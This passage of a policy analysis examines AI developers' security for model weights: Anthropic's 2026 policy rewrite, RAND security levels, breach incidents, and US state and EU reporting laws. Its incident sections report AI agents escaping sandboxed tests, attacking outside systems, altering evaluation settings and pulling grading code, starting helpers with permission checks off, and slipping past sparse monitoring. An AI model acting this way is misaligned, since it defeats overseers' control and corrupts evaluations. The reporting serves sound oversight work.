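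The last reason was that the higher standards might be impossible for one company to meet. Anthropic cited RAND's 2024 judgment that SL5 was not yet possible. This explains why Anthropic wouldn't promise SL5, but not why it stopped promising SL4. Williams and Freund treat the old ASL-4 standard as equivalent to SL4, which RAND did not call impossible. Anthropic had said it might need more than ASL-4 for the most capable models, so RAND's judgment is somewhat relevant to the old policy. But the case for dropping SL4 depends mostly on the burden it would place on a company acting alone.

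Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 in ways that were easy to satisfy. It rejected that option because such definitions would have undermined the intent of the policy.

Another problem with the old rules, according to Williams and Freund, was that they gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, since doing so could have forced the company to pause. The pressure was growing by early 2026. On February 10, Anthropic said it was becoming hard to rule out that its models could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. Crossing that threshold would not have required ASL-4 security, but crossing the next one would have. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the lower threshold.

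### Was it ever a commitment?

Critics argue that a standard is not a commitment if the company revises it whenever the standard starts to constrain it. They have a good case, because Anthropic narrowed its promise about theft by insiders just before the ASL-3 standard took effect, and dropped its promise about theft by states before any model triggered it.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz made a similar case in two posts. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he argued that a company is accountable for breaking a promise, and for making one it was bound to break, even if breaking it is right. The post quotes Habryka's view that the old policy was "obviously unworkable" and that Anthropic should never have published it. In the companion post, he concluded that Anthropic now had "almost no meaningful commitments at all around decisions about model releases", since it promises to make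 a good argument for safety but also decides which arguments are good.

In its defense, Anthropic says it always described the policy as something that would change, and that the exception for careless competitors was already in the written policy. Williams and Freund accept much of this, and they never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. But they say the company gave the impression that the promise was binding and failed to correct people who believed it.

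In their view, Anthropic had three options. It could have paused and fallen behind, or kept the promise and used the exception when the time came. Keeping the promise would have tempted it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They preferred the third option, which was to drop the promise openly, explain why and add other measures. Their first reaction to version 3.0 was negative, mainly because of the pause, but they became more positive as they studied it.

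Williams and Freund also stress that Anthropic weakened its promise to add stronger protections but did not lower any it already had. The old policy set a high level of future protection that Anthropic could reduce if competitors were careless, while the new one sets a lower level that it raises if others do or if it has a clear lead. Their finding covers only the February 2026 rewrite, so it doesn't contradict the criticism that Anthropic had narrowed the ASL-3 standard nine months earlier.

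Anthropic says the need to comply with its old policy pushed it to develop stronger safeguards, and that it put the ASL-3 standard in place at a reasonable cost. This is the company's own account, but it fits the history. The promises worked as targets while Anthropic could meet them without giving up much, but they did not hold when keeping them might have meant losing its position, which is when outsiders would most need to rely on them.

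### What replaced the old promises

Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists goals for security and other safety work. It calls them "not hard commitments but rather public goals", and will report whether it achieves them. It may change the goals, but says it will try not to make them easier just because it can't meet them. It keeps old versions online so readers can check what changed. By April 2026, Anthropic had met two of the first goals.

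The second replacement is a Risk Report every three to six months. In each report, Anthropic must describe its protections, assess the remaining risk and explain whether the benefits of its models justify that risk. It must also discuss any Roadmap goals it missed. If it considers a model's risks significant in absolute terms, it has to say so, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous.

Anthropic also promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor that finds much better protection, if it can do so at a similar or lower cost. It won't necessarily delay a model to do this.

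These measures give outsiders more information than the old policy did, particularly about models that Anthropic uses only internally. But missing a goal would now only embarrass the company, whereas it was supposed to stop training if it failed to meet the old standard. Williams and Freund also note that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the published reports. They suggest Anthropic could have promised a minimum budget or staff for the Roadmap, or required its board to approve the release of very capable models.

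The four updates between April and July 2026 did not restore the commitment to pause or the promise of security against states. In version 3.1, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should. Version 3.4, from July, requires Anthropic to disclose when it has removed material from a public Risk Report. It also requires the company to give the complete report to at least 200 employees, rather than to everyone with regular clearance. The rest of that group gets a version with minimal cuts. This helps protect sensitive details as the company grows, but fewer employees can now check whether a published report leaves out something important.

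## How secure are the developers in practice?

A safety framework shows what a company has promised, but its actual security may be better or worse. Outsiders have to judge that security from the developers' own accounts, a few assessments and publicly known incidents. These suggest that OpenAI and Anthropic could stop most criminals from stealing their weights, but not a capable state that made the theft a priority.

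### What Anthropic has done

In early April 2026, Anthropic's security team began a company-wide effort to strengthen the company's defenses, which took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. Anthropic explained in August that its exposure had been growing faster than its defenses. Its Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, employees were running more autonomous agents than its access rules and monitoring could handle, and the company kept adding new infrastructure.

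The company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers temporarily left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its usual work, and most had done so by early summer.

Several of the changes make weights harder to steal. Anthropic reduced the number of accounts with standing access to the systems that hold them, including automated accounts, which two-party authorization doesn't cover. It set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. Internal services must now verify each other's identity before they communicate, so an intruder who controls one service can't easily pose as another. The company also retired old configurations and shared services, and it now logs more activity on each machine.

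These steps are sensible, but some came late. Anthropic reported limits on outgoing data in May 2025, yet almost a year later some of its clusters still did not block outbound connections by default. It also doesn't say how many accounts kept their access. Its description would fit a cut from 500 accounts to either 400 or 20, for example, and a thief would have far fewer accounts to try if only 20 remained.

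The effort missed the environments where Anthropic and its partners test models, including the one from which Claude models broke into real computer systems. Anthropic says it had largely relied on a single layer of defense there, the configuration of the environment. After the incidents, it moved its riskiest internal hacking tests into stronger isolation and added a monitor that blocks escape attempts as they happen. It also searched the records of recent internal tests and found several misconfigured environments. Models had exploited the mistakes but had not broken into any outside systems.

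### What other developers have disclosed

Recent reporting on OpenAI's security mostly concerns personnel and physical security. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes a Financial Times investigation from November. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and Aristedes Mahairas, who spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, has been its head of corporate security since August 2025. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, sits on its board. The company uses turnstiles and "tented spaces" to separate parts of its offices, and has different access rules for private and public meeting rooms.

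Anthropic has recruited from intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff. It told the Financial Times that it vets personnel strictly. Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building that other employees can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

Measures like these mainly protect algorithmic secrets, which people can overhear or read off a screen, but they also help against physical theft and spies on the staff. In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said that people using false identities had already tried to get jobs there, and that states or competitors might pressure employees after they join. The number of such applicants Anthropic failed to detect is unknown.

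Google DeepMind's 2025 paper sets out principles for controlling access but does not measure how well the company follows them. Comparing the companies would require the same facts about each, such as how many people can copy the weights, how much data can leave each day and what happened when testers tried to steal a model. Without those facts, the developer that publishes the most about its security may be the most open rather than the most secure.

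### The December 2026 assessments

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported on security assessments of OpenAI and Anthropic. Two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that both companies were at or just below SL3 on RAND's scale (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). That would be enough to keep out crime syndicates but not skilled hackers working for a government.

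Brianna Rosen, a former official on the White House National Security Council who has studied both companies' security, said the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, saw a mismatch between what the companies say about the risks and what they spend on security. Mehta (2026), *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, quotes her as saying that they could do much more and "should frankly be required to".

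Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems. This is a serious limitation, because an assessor without access has to rely on documents and on people willing to talk, and can't check whether an approval rule has exceptions or whether an alarm works. The assessors could have missed weaknesses as easily as good defenses that Anthropic keeps secret. The ratings also reached the public through anonymous sources, and Reuters could not verify the report.

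The objection matters less for the main conclusion, which Anthropic accepts. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) reviews the weight-security appendix of the report the company published that month. Anthropic still places sophisticated insiders and states that use new chains of zero-days outside the scope of its protections, and says that no frontier developer can currently stop such attackers.

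Anthropic's account also supports Rosen on the narrower question, since SL3 is meant to stop the insiders whom Anthropic excludes. It is harder to tell whether OpenAI has the same gap, because its framework doesn't name the attackers OpenAI intends to stop.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* similarly describes security at frontier companies in general as "broadly equivalent" to SL3. The three judgments probably draw on some of the same people and documents, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate tests of the defenses would be. None of them describes an attempt to steal the weights. The rating is best treated as an informed estimate that could be wrong by perhaps half a level. Even if the companies' security is half a level better than rated, it falls short of what RAND recommends against the most capable states.

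The estimate still suggests progress. The Washington Times (2024) reported that Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US agencies, had spoken to insiders at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other developers and found very poor protection against espionage at some of them. If both the estimate and Gladstone's finding are right, the leading companies have improved considerably in two and a half years.

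Anthropic expects securing model weights to get harder. It rents computing power from a growing number of providers, some with weaker security than others. Models' hacking abilities are improving faster than defenses. Weights also become more tempting to steal as developers restrict other ways of getting at a model's abilities, for instance by checking customers' identities and making distillation harder.

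The August report lists ten controls that protect the weights, but Anthropic removed its caveats about six of them from the public version and did not say which six. This is reasonable because the caveats could help attackers, but it means readers can't tell whether a given control works everywhere or has a large exception.

### What intruders have reached

The best-documented incidents at the two companies did not, as far as anyone has disclosed, involve the theft of weights.

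| Date | Incident | What the intruder reached | Were weights taken? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | A hacker entered OpenAI's internal messaging | Staff discussions of its technology | No, according to press reports |
| April 2026 | Contractors used Anthropic's models without permission | Use of Mythos Preview and other models | No, according to Anthropic |
| July 2026 | OpenAI's own agents entered its research computers | Evaluation settings and private grading code | None reported |
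| September 2026 | The security startup Hacktron entered OpenAI | Two employees' accounts | None reported |
| October 2026 | The security startup Cathedral entered Anthropic's business systems | Internal messages, salary records and some customer details | No, according to Anthropic |
| October 2026 | Police arrested an OpenAI engineer over a hidden recording device | Possibly conversations in an executive meeting room | OpenAI saw no sign of it |

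The dates for the two startups are when their break-ins became public.

The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had gained access to OpenAI's internal messages in 2023 and taken details from a forum where employees discussed their latest work. The hacker did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models, so the company lost algorithmic secrets at most.

According to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026), the startup Cathedral said its AI agents broke into those systems in less than 12 hours through another company's software. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion but said Cathedral had exaggerated the risk and broken the rules of its bug bounty program, which pays outsiders who report flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed the standards for security research.

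Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #192*, called this the scariest of the autumn's hacks, because both Anthropic and OpenAI do much of their work in Slack, the messaging service that the testers reached. The concern is justified even though the weights are stored elsewhere, because someone who can read a company's messages may learn how it trains its models, which engineers handle the weights and how they ask each other for approval. That knowledge would make a later attack on an engineer's account more convincing.

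Most of Anthropic's teams had met their hardening targets by early summer, but the break-in came to light in October. The hardening work focused on the computing clusters and Anthropic's own services, whereas Cathedral came in through a supplier. Anthropic may now protect its weights much better without having made its office software much safer.

**Employees' accounts.** *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026) reported in September that participants in a bug-hunting program had used Anthropic's model to get into OpenAI's product. This was probably the Hacktron case, which Harjas cites as evidence that the companies are easy to break into.

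An attacker who takes over an ordinary employee's account is still several steps from the weights, and approval rules and limits on outbound data also protect them. Hacktron and Cathedral showed that a small team can get through the outer defenses cheaply, but neither published an attempt to breach the inner ones.

Developers should assume that a state will eventually get an employee's account, because it has the resources to do so. Their security against states therefore depends almost entirely on the defenses that limit what an attacker can do with that account, and no public incident has tested those.

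People can gain unauthorized access to a model without stealing its weights. In April 2026, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors at companies that label its training data had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that lets software send requests to a model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that this route stayed open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the filters that block help with biological weapons.

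The contractors could use the model but not copy it. Anthropic stopped them within 90 minutes of learning about the problem and fixed the flaw the same day. It could have done neither if they had stolen the weights. But for those two weeks the contractors had much of what a thief wants, and they got it through a supplier's platform without accessing the weight store.

**Agents inside the company.** On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced that it had detected an autonomous attack on its systems. Days later, OpenAI revealed that its own models were responsible (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #78*, 2026). The models had used a previously unknown flaw to escape a sealed test environment. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unapproved message board.

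The incident inside OpenAI matters more for weight security than the attack on Hugging Face, which got the most attention. In a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), OpenAI said that on July 19 five agents had built on other agents' work to run commands on its research computers. They changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. METR concluded that the agents in the Hugging Face attack were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation scored them.

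The agents took no weights, but this provides little reassurance because weights would have been no use for their purpose. A thief who has taken over a test machine needs to make much the same move, from a place with few privileges to computers that hold valuable research. The agents showed that this was possible at OpenAI in July. There is no public information on how far those computers were from the weights.

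Anthropic had a milder case. According to ai.rud.is, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources, and neither Anthropic's logs nor its automated monitoring covered that employee's use of AI. Old instructions led the agent to start helper agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted many of other people's jobs. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record that could confirm this. It has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks. Its later monitoring doesn't cover every employee or all work on sensitive clusters.

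TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026) reported that police had arrested an OpenAI engineer on October 9, accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room that executives used. The engineer has pleaded not guilty. If the charge is true, the device threatened the company's plans and secrets more than its weights, because it would have recorded conversations rather than copied files. The case still illustrates the limits of turnstiles and separate meeting rooms against insiders, because an engineer may have good reason to be in the building.

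### Has anyone stolen a frontier model's weights?

Nobody has publicly confirmed such a theft. Bengio and colleagues knew of none as of December 2025, and none of the incidents that have come to light since is a confirmed case. The two leaks that RAND counted, from Meta and Mistral, were different because both companies had already shared the weights with outsiders.

The worst outcomes, such as criminals selling access to an unguarded copy of Claude or GPT, have not happened openly. This is encouraging, but the record is too short to prove much. Models that could seriously help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks have existed only since about 2025, so the most motivated thieves may have had less than two years to try.

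### Why silence is weak evidence

A theft might have happened without the developer noticing, since copying the weights leaves the original untouched. Anthropic has been unusually open about its recent record, which shows how often a company can overlook serious problems in its own systems.

Anthropic learned about the contractors from an outside tip, and it noticed the unmonitored agents because they deleted other people's work. The earliest break-in by one of its models during testing occurred in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months, according to a letter to Anthropic from the office of US Representative Casar. Anthropic began looking for such cases on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own. The evidence was already in its records, and it published its findings within a week of starting to look. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, asks why anyone should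 trust the company's assurance that it would notice a model misbehaving elsewhere.

Three months would be long enough for a theft, because an intruder taking 10 gigabytes a day, as in the earlier examples, would have 900 gigabytes after 90 days unnoticed. Slowing a theft therefore helps only if somebody checks the alarms. The comparison with Anthropic's test runs is rough, because the company monitors traffic from its weight stores much more closely than it monitored those runs.

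Logs can also fail. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on the platforms where outside workers rate its models' answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they held around 133 million exchanges. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off the record of what they would have caught. Anthropic later searched the stored conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse. It said the discovery made it think it was more likely to have other problems of this kind that it did not know about.

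Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents is uneven too. One monitor covers all of certain kinds of internal traffic, while another checks only 0.2% of some requests. If an agent made 100 such requests, the second monitor would have an 18% chance of checking at least one of them, and would then have to recognize it as suspicious. A METR employee who spent three weeks attacking the system in February and March found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed.

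A developer that detected a theft might keep it secret. In April 2023, OpenAI told its staff about that year's intrusion, but the public learned of it from the press more than a year later. OpenAI's leaders had decided against an announcement because the hacker took no customer data and, they believed, had no ties to a foreign government. Developers now have more to lose from disclosing a theft, including customers, investors and government contracts. Investigators may also ask a victim to stay quiet while they follow a lead. Some laws now require developers to report certain incidents, but developers can't report thefts they haven't detected.

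Whether a theft of model weights would become public depends mostly on who the thief is. Most of the ways a criminal gang could profit from the weights, such as demanding a ransom, would expose the theft, and so would an activist publishing them. If either had stolen a leading model a year ago, people would probably know by now. The lack of public reports is therefore fairly good evidence against a successful theft by criminals.

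A state intelligence service that stole a model would have every reason to keep the theft secret. It could run the model on its own machines for research or hacking, and outsiders who saw only the results could easily attribute them to the service's own talent or to an open-weight model. States can also get into networks that are harder to enter than an AI company's. AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) reports that American officials suspect China-linked hackers of entering sensitive networks used by the CIA and the FBI.

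The lack of public reports of a theft is weaker evidence against theft by a state than against theft by criminals. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a state has stolen a frontier model, and a 25% chance that the public would have heard about it if so. Hearing nothing should lower the first estimate only to about 16%. For theft by criminals, the chance of hearing might be 90%, and the same 20% estimate would fall to about 2%. The inputs are guesses, but the gap between the two results doesn't depend much on their exact values.

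The evidence against a theft by China in particular is somewhat better. Chinese developers have gone to great trouble to distill American models, including using thousands of fake accounts to query Claude, and their best models still trail by several months. A company that had the weights of a leading Claude model would have little need for those accounts. This suggests that Chinese companies don't have current American weights. It is weaker evidence about the Chinese government, which might keep a stolen model from Chinese companies to avoid revealing the theft, and almost no evidence about models that American developers have never released. Anthropic's August report mentions one of these, an internal model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Outsiders would have trouble recognizing its work if someone else were running it.

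## What does the law require?

California, New York and Illinois have turned parts of the companies' voluntary frameworks into legal duties, and the European Union has added a duty of its own. None of the three state laws sets a minimum level of security for weights or requires a developer to report a theft until it has led to death or injury. The European rules are stricter on both points, mainly for companies that have signed the EU's code of practice.

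### Three similar state laws

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), although some of its main duties begin a year later.

Lawmakers in New York and Illinois copied much of California's wording. All three laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Most duties apply to "large" developers, whose revenue, including their affiliates' revenue, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed the computing threshold today, and that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. The law firm thinks the laws reach almost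 every major developer in the world, because people in these states can use their models.

A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover ten topics, including "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer", whether by insiders or outsiders. The table follows the texts in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

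| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published practices for securing weights | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2028 |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Weight incidents that developers must report | Access, alteration or theft that results in death or bodily injury | The same | The same |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after having good reason to believe it happened | The same as New York |
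| Who gets the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency and the attorney general |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The same as New York |

None of the laws defines "unreleased." The natural reading is that weights stay unreleased until the developer publishes them, so the duty would cover a model like Claude that customers can use but not download. A developer could argue that the duty ends when the model goes on sale, in which case it would not cover the many copies that serve customers.

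The duties also depend on who trained the model. If a cloud company hosts another developer's model, these laws don't require the cloud company's framework to cover that model's weights. The developer's framework should cover them, but the laws don't specify how it should deal with a partner's data center.

Smaller companies have fewer duties. A startup that trains a frontier model but earns less than $500 million doesn't have to publish how it guards the weights. It does have to report critical incidents, but the fines in all three laws apply only to large developers.

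### How New York narrowed its definition

The original RAISE Act, as shown in New York State Senate records, defined an incident to include the theft, accidental release or escape of model weights, or unauthorized access to them, if it provided evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. It did not require an injury, so stealing a model that could help someone build a biological weapon would very likely have qualified on the day of the theft.

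Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed an amendment making those changes in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment replaced the definition with California's. It also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

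New York may still be able to require reports of thefts that have not yet hurt anyone. The amended law lets the new office write rules and consider further reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. If the office required these reports, a developer might challenge the rule in court because the legislature had just removed that duty.

### The European duty

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to provide "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for each model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

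The Act does not define "adequate". A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, fills in the details and gives companies one accepted way to show that they comply. In August 2025 the European Commission (2025) listed Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security, the one that covers weights. Meta had refused to sign, and none of the leading Chinese developers was on the list. Companies that haven't signed must still obey the Act and show in some other way that their security is adequate.

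The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires each signatory to set a "Security Goal" that names the attackers it intends to stop. These must include insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and any other attackers the company expects. The Code doesn't name state attackers, but Anthropic, for example, has said publicly that states may target it, so it would have trouble arguing that it doesn't expect them. The Commission would then have to decide whether a company can leave out an attacker that it expects but can't stop.

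An appendix lists security measures, including:

- **Copies:** a register of every device and location that stores the weights, with alerts if anyone copies them to an unmanaged device.
- **Encryption:** strong encryption in storage and in transit, and confidential computing "as appropriate" while the model is running.
- **Access:** a check at least every six months of which people and programs can reach the weights, and limits on output rates.
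- **Insiders:** background checks for anyone who might reasonably get access to the weights, and training in how to recognize and report insider threats.
- **Testing:** frequent attempts to break in, tests of employees' integrity, and a team that responds to alerts.

These measures don't correspond to any one RAND level. They include confidential computing, which RAND introduces at SL4, but omit the SL3 requirement that a second person approve access to the weights. A signatory can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same purpose, and can phase the measures in as its models become more capable. It needs outside security reviews only if it lacks enough in-house expertise.

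A signatory doesn't have to follow the Code's security commitment for a model that is less capable than at least one open-weight model. This is sensible, because a thief would gain little from stealing such a model. However, the Code doesn't specify which capabilities count, so it is unclear whether the exemption would cover a model that is worse than Kimi K3 at building websites but much better at hacking.

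Before selling a model, signatories must send the EU's AI Office a report describing the Security Goal, the measures and how they meet the goal. The report should also explain how far the measures follow relevant guidance, and the Code gives RAND's 2024 report as an example. The AI Office gets the signatories' reports without redactions, except where national security law requires them, so it should know more about the companies' weight security than the public does. But a company that keeps a model for its own use doesn't have to send a report on it, even though the Code requires security throughout development.

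The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. It can demand information, examine models and order recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times California's limit for a single violation.

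### An insider copies the weights

Suppose that on March 1, 2027, an engineer at a large American developer copies the weights of its best model, which is on sale in Europe. The security team finds out on March 10. Nobody has yet used the copy to hurt anyone.

The three state laws don't require the developer to tell anyone about the theft, because it has not resulted in death or injury. All three also have a 24-hour rule for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but it doesn't apply here because it covers only events that already count as critical safety incidents.

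A developer that has signed the European code almost certainly has to report the theft of its model weights to the AI Office. BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives the deadline as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and few breaches would be more serious for an AI company than losing its best model. A company that hasn't signed might argue that it has nothing to report yet, because the AI Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as death or serious harm to property.

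Suppose the developer then learns on June 1 that someone has used the stolen copy in an attack that injured people.

| Law | Deadline for reporting the theft itself | Deadline once the developer knows of the injuries |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | None | June 16 |
| New York RAISE Act | None | June 4 |
| Illinois SB 315 | None | June 4 |
| EU code of practice | March 15 | Already reported |

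A European regulator would therefore hear about the theft more than eleven weeks before the developer had to tell any of the three American states. The June dates also assume the developer learns that the stolen copy contributed to an attack, which it may never do. If a government stole the weights and used them quietly for research, the developer might never have to report the theft under the American laws.

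The developer can stay silent, but all three laws prohibit it from making materially misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risks, unless it makes them reasonably and in good faith. It could therefore be fined for publishing a report in April that described its weights as secure. It could also be fined if the engineer succeeded because it hadn't followed its own framework, although these laws don't require it to report that failure.

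An employee might reveal the theft instead. SB 53 protects staff who work on the risk of critical incidents if they tell the attorney general or a federal authority about a substantial danger to public safety or a violation of the law. The whistleblower part of the law also defines an incident more broadly, to include the theft of weights that results in property damage or loss. That may widen the group of protected employees, but it doesn't require the company to report anything.

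The developer would also have good reason to call the police, who might recover the stolen copy before it spread. Securities law or the developer's contracts might require it to tell investors or customers. But OpenAI chose not to announce a 2023 intrusion into its systems, which shows why governments may not want to rely on companies to decide what to disclose.

### Standards that developers write for themselves

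A company could comply with SB 53 by publishing a framework with weak security and following it. The law requires the framework to describe how the company secures its weights, but not to name an attacker, reach a RAND level or include any particular control. A company that lowers its standard must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite, which dropped its promise of security against states, came after SB 53 took effect, and nothing in the law prohibited the change.

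The laws may even discourage ambitious security promises. A developer that promises two-party authorization for all access to weights risks a fine every time it makes an exception, but it would risk very little by promising only "appropriate" controls. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company that counts as large, and the security team that RAND recommends for SL3 would cost several times the fine every year. Bad publicity is probably a stronger deterrent, but only if the public learns of the violation.

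Few people can check whether developers follow their frameworks. The law firm Akerman observes that neither California nor New York yet has a clear way to do so. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, according to a California State Assembly analysis (*SB 53*), but lawmakers left this requirement out of the final law.

Illinois will require such audits two years earlier than that draft would have. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor can read the unredacted documents, assess the company's internal controls and report any material departures from the law's requirements, including the duty to follow the framework. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

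How much an audit improves weight security will depend on what the developer promises in its framework. If the developer promises that two people approve every request for the weights, an auditor can look for exceptions. If it promises only "rigorous security protocols", as NVIDIA did in 2025, the auditor has little to check. The auditor doesn't have to try to steal the weights or judge whether the standard is high enough for the model.

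The European code gives the developer less discretion, because it lists measures and requires a justification for replacing them. It also requires a "state-of-the-art" framework. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) quotes the Code's definition of this as the forefront of research and technology, "beyond best practice". The wording therefore requires a signatory to keep improving as others do, but its practical effect depends largely on whether the AI Office has enough skilled staff to challenge a company's account of its own security. The experts who led the drafting of the chapter wanted the Office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people.

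There is a reasonable case for the American approach. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to put SB 53 into practice, argues that governments may lock in rules that don't work if they regulate too early, but leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 lets companies design their own safeguards and publish the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. This argument has some force for weight security, since even RAND's experts disagreed about the higher levels.

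Singer and colleagues nevertheless consider SB 53 only a first step. They conclude that California needs better outside assessment and must make sure the government is told enough about serious incidents. They also stress that early decisions, such as how detailed the frameworks must be and how officials sort incident reports, will shape the law's effect for years. One author has since joined Anthropic. Another now works at the state's Office of Emergency Services, so the group's advice may well reach the people making those decisions.

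The law does little to check what companies say about stolen weights. Uncertainty about the right security standard is a poor reason for this gap, because a government can require companies to report thefts without knowing how to prevent them. Those reports would also give lawmakers the evidence they need to set a standard later.

### Federal proposals

The federal government has no binding standard for weight security at AI developers. Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, set up a voluntary program to test models' hacking abilities. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that the director of the National Security Agency sets the classified standard and decides which models meet it. The government then asks participating developers for up to 30 days' access to those models before the developers release them to "trusted partners",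 such as operators of critical infrastructure. The program measures how dangerous a model is, which is useful for deciding how well to guard it, but doesn't test the developer's security.

The federation objects that nobody outside the agencies can catch their mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors. These centers have secure buildings and experience with classified work, and don't depend on AI companies for money. The proposal is about testing models, but the same qualities would suit an examiner of weight security. The federation also wants the government to publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

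Anthropic has proposed a broader federal law. In its June 2026 framework for advanced AI, Anthropic (2026) recommends that developers report any unauthorized exfiltration of a covered model's weights within 15 days, whether or not anyone has been hurt. In the example of the engineer, the deadline would be March 25. Developers would also have to:

- maintain a security program that is "robust to external and insider threats" and matches the consequences of a theft;
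- describe the program publicly in general terms, and give a federal agency the details on request;
- test their defenses regularly, including against insiders, and tell the agency what kinds of weakness they found and whether they had fixed them;
- certify every year that they follow their framework, with fines that rise with worldwide revenue.

Anthropic would also require outside evaluators, though mainly to assess the risks from models and companies' reports about them. For weight security, it suggests trials in which government agencies run or join the break-in tests. Such trials would provide better evidence than an audit of documents. Anthropic also opposes letting a weak federal law override state laws. This matters for SB 53, which does not apply where federal law preempts it.

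The proposal would fix the biggest gap in the state laws, but it wouldn't create a common scale for measuring security. Anthropic names no RAND level, and somebody would still have to decide how much security is appropriate given the consequences of a particular theft. If the agency took "robust to insider threats" literally, Anthropic might fall short, since its protections aren't meant to stop the insiders with the most access.

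## Could a developer be made secure against states, and at what cost?

Stopping a state from stealing model weights would take changes to buildings, chips, hiring and daily research that no developer has completed, and a duty to report thefts would not substitute for them. The most detailed plan for these changes comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort named after RAND's highest security level. SL5 is meant to withstand most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

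### The SL5 Task Force

The task force began in March 2025. Its leaders are Lisa Thiergart and Philip Reiner, who heads the Institute for Security and Technology. In May 2025 Thiergart put its size at about 40 people. By March 2026 its technical group alone had 100, including security engineers from frontier developers, government specialists and data center operators. The task force wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, but it doesn't ask them to operate at SL5 now.

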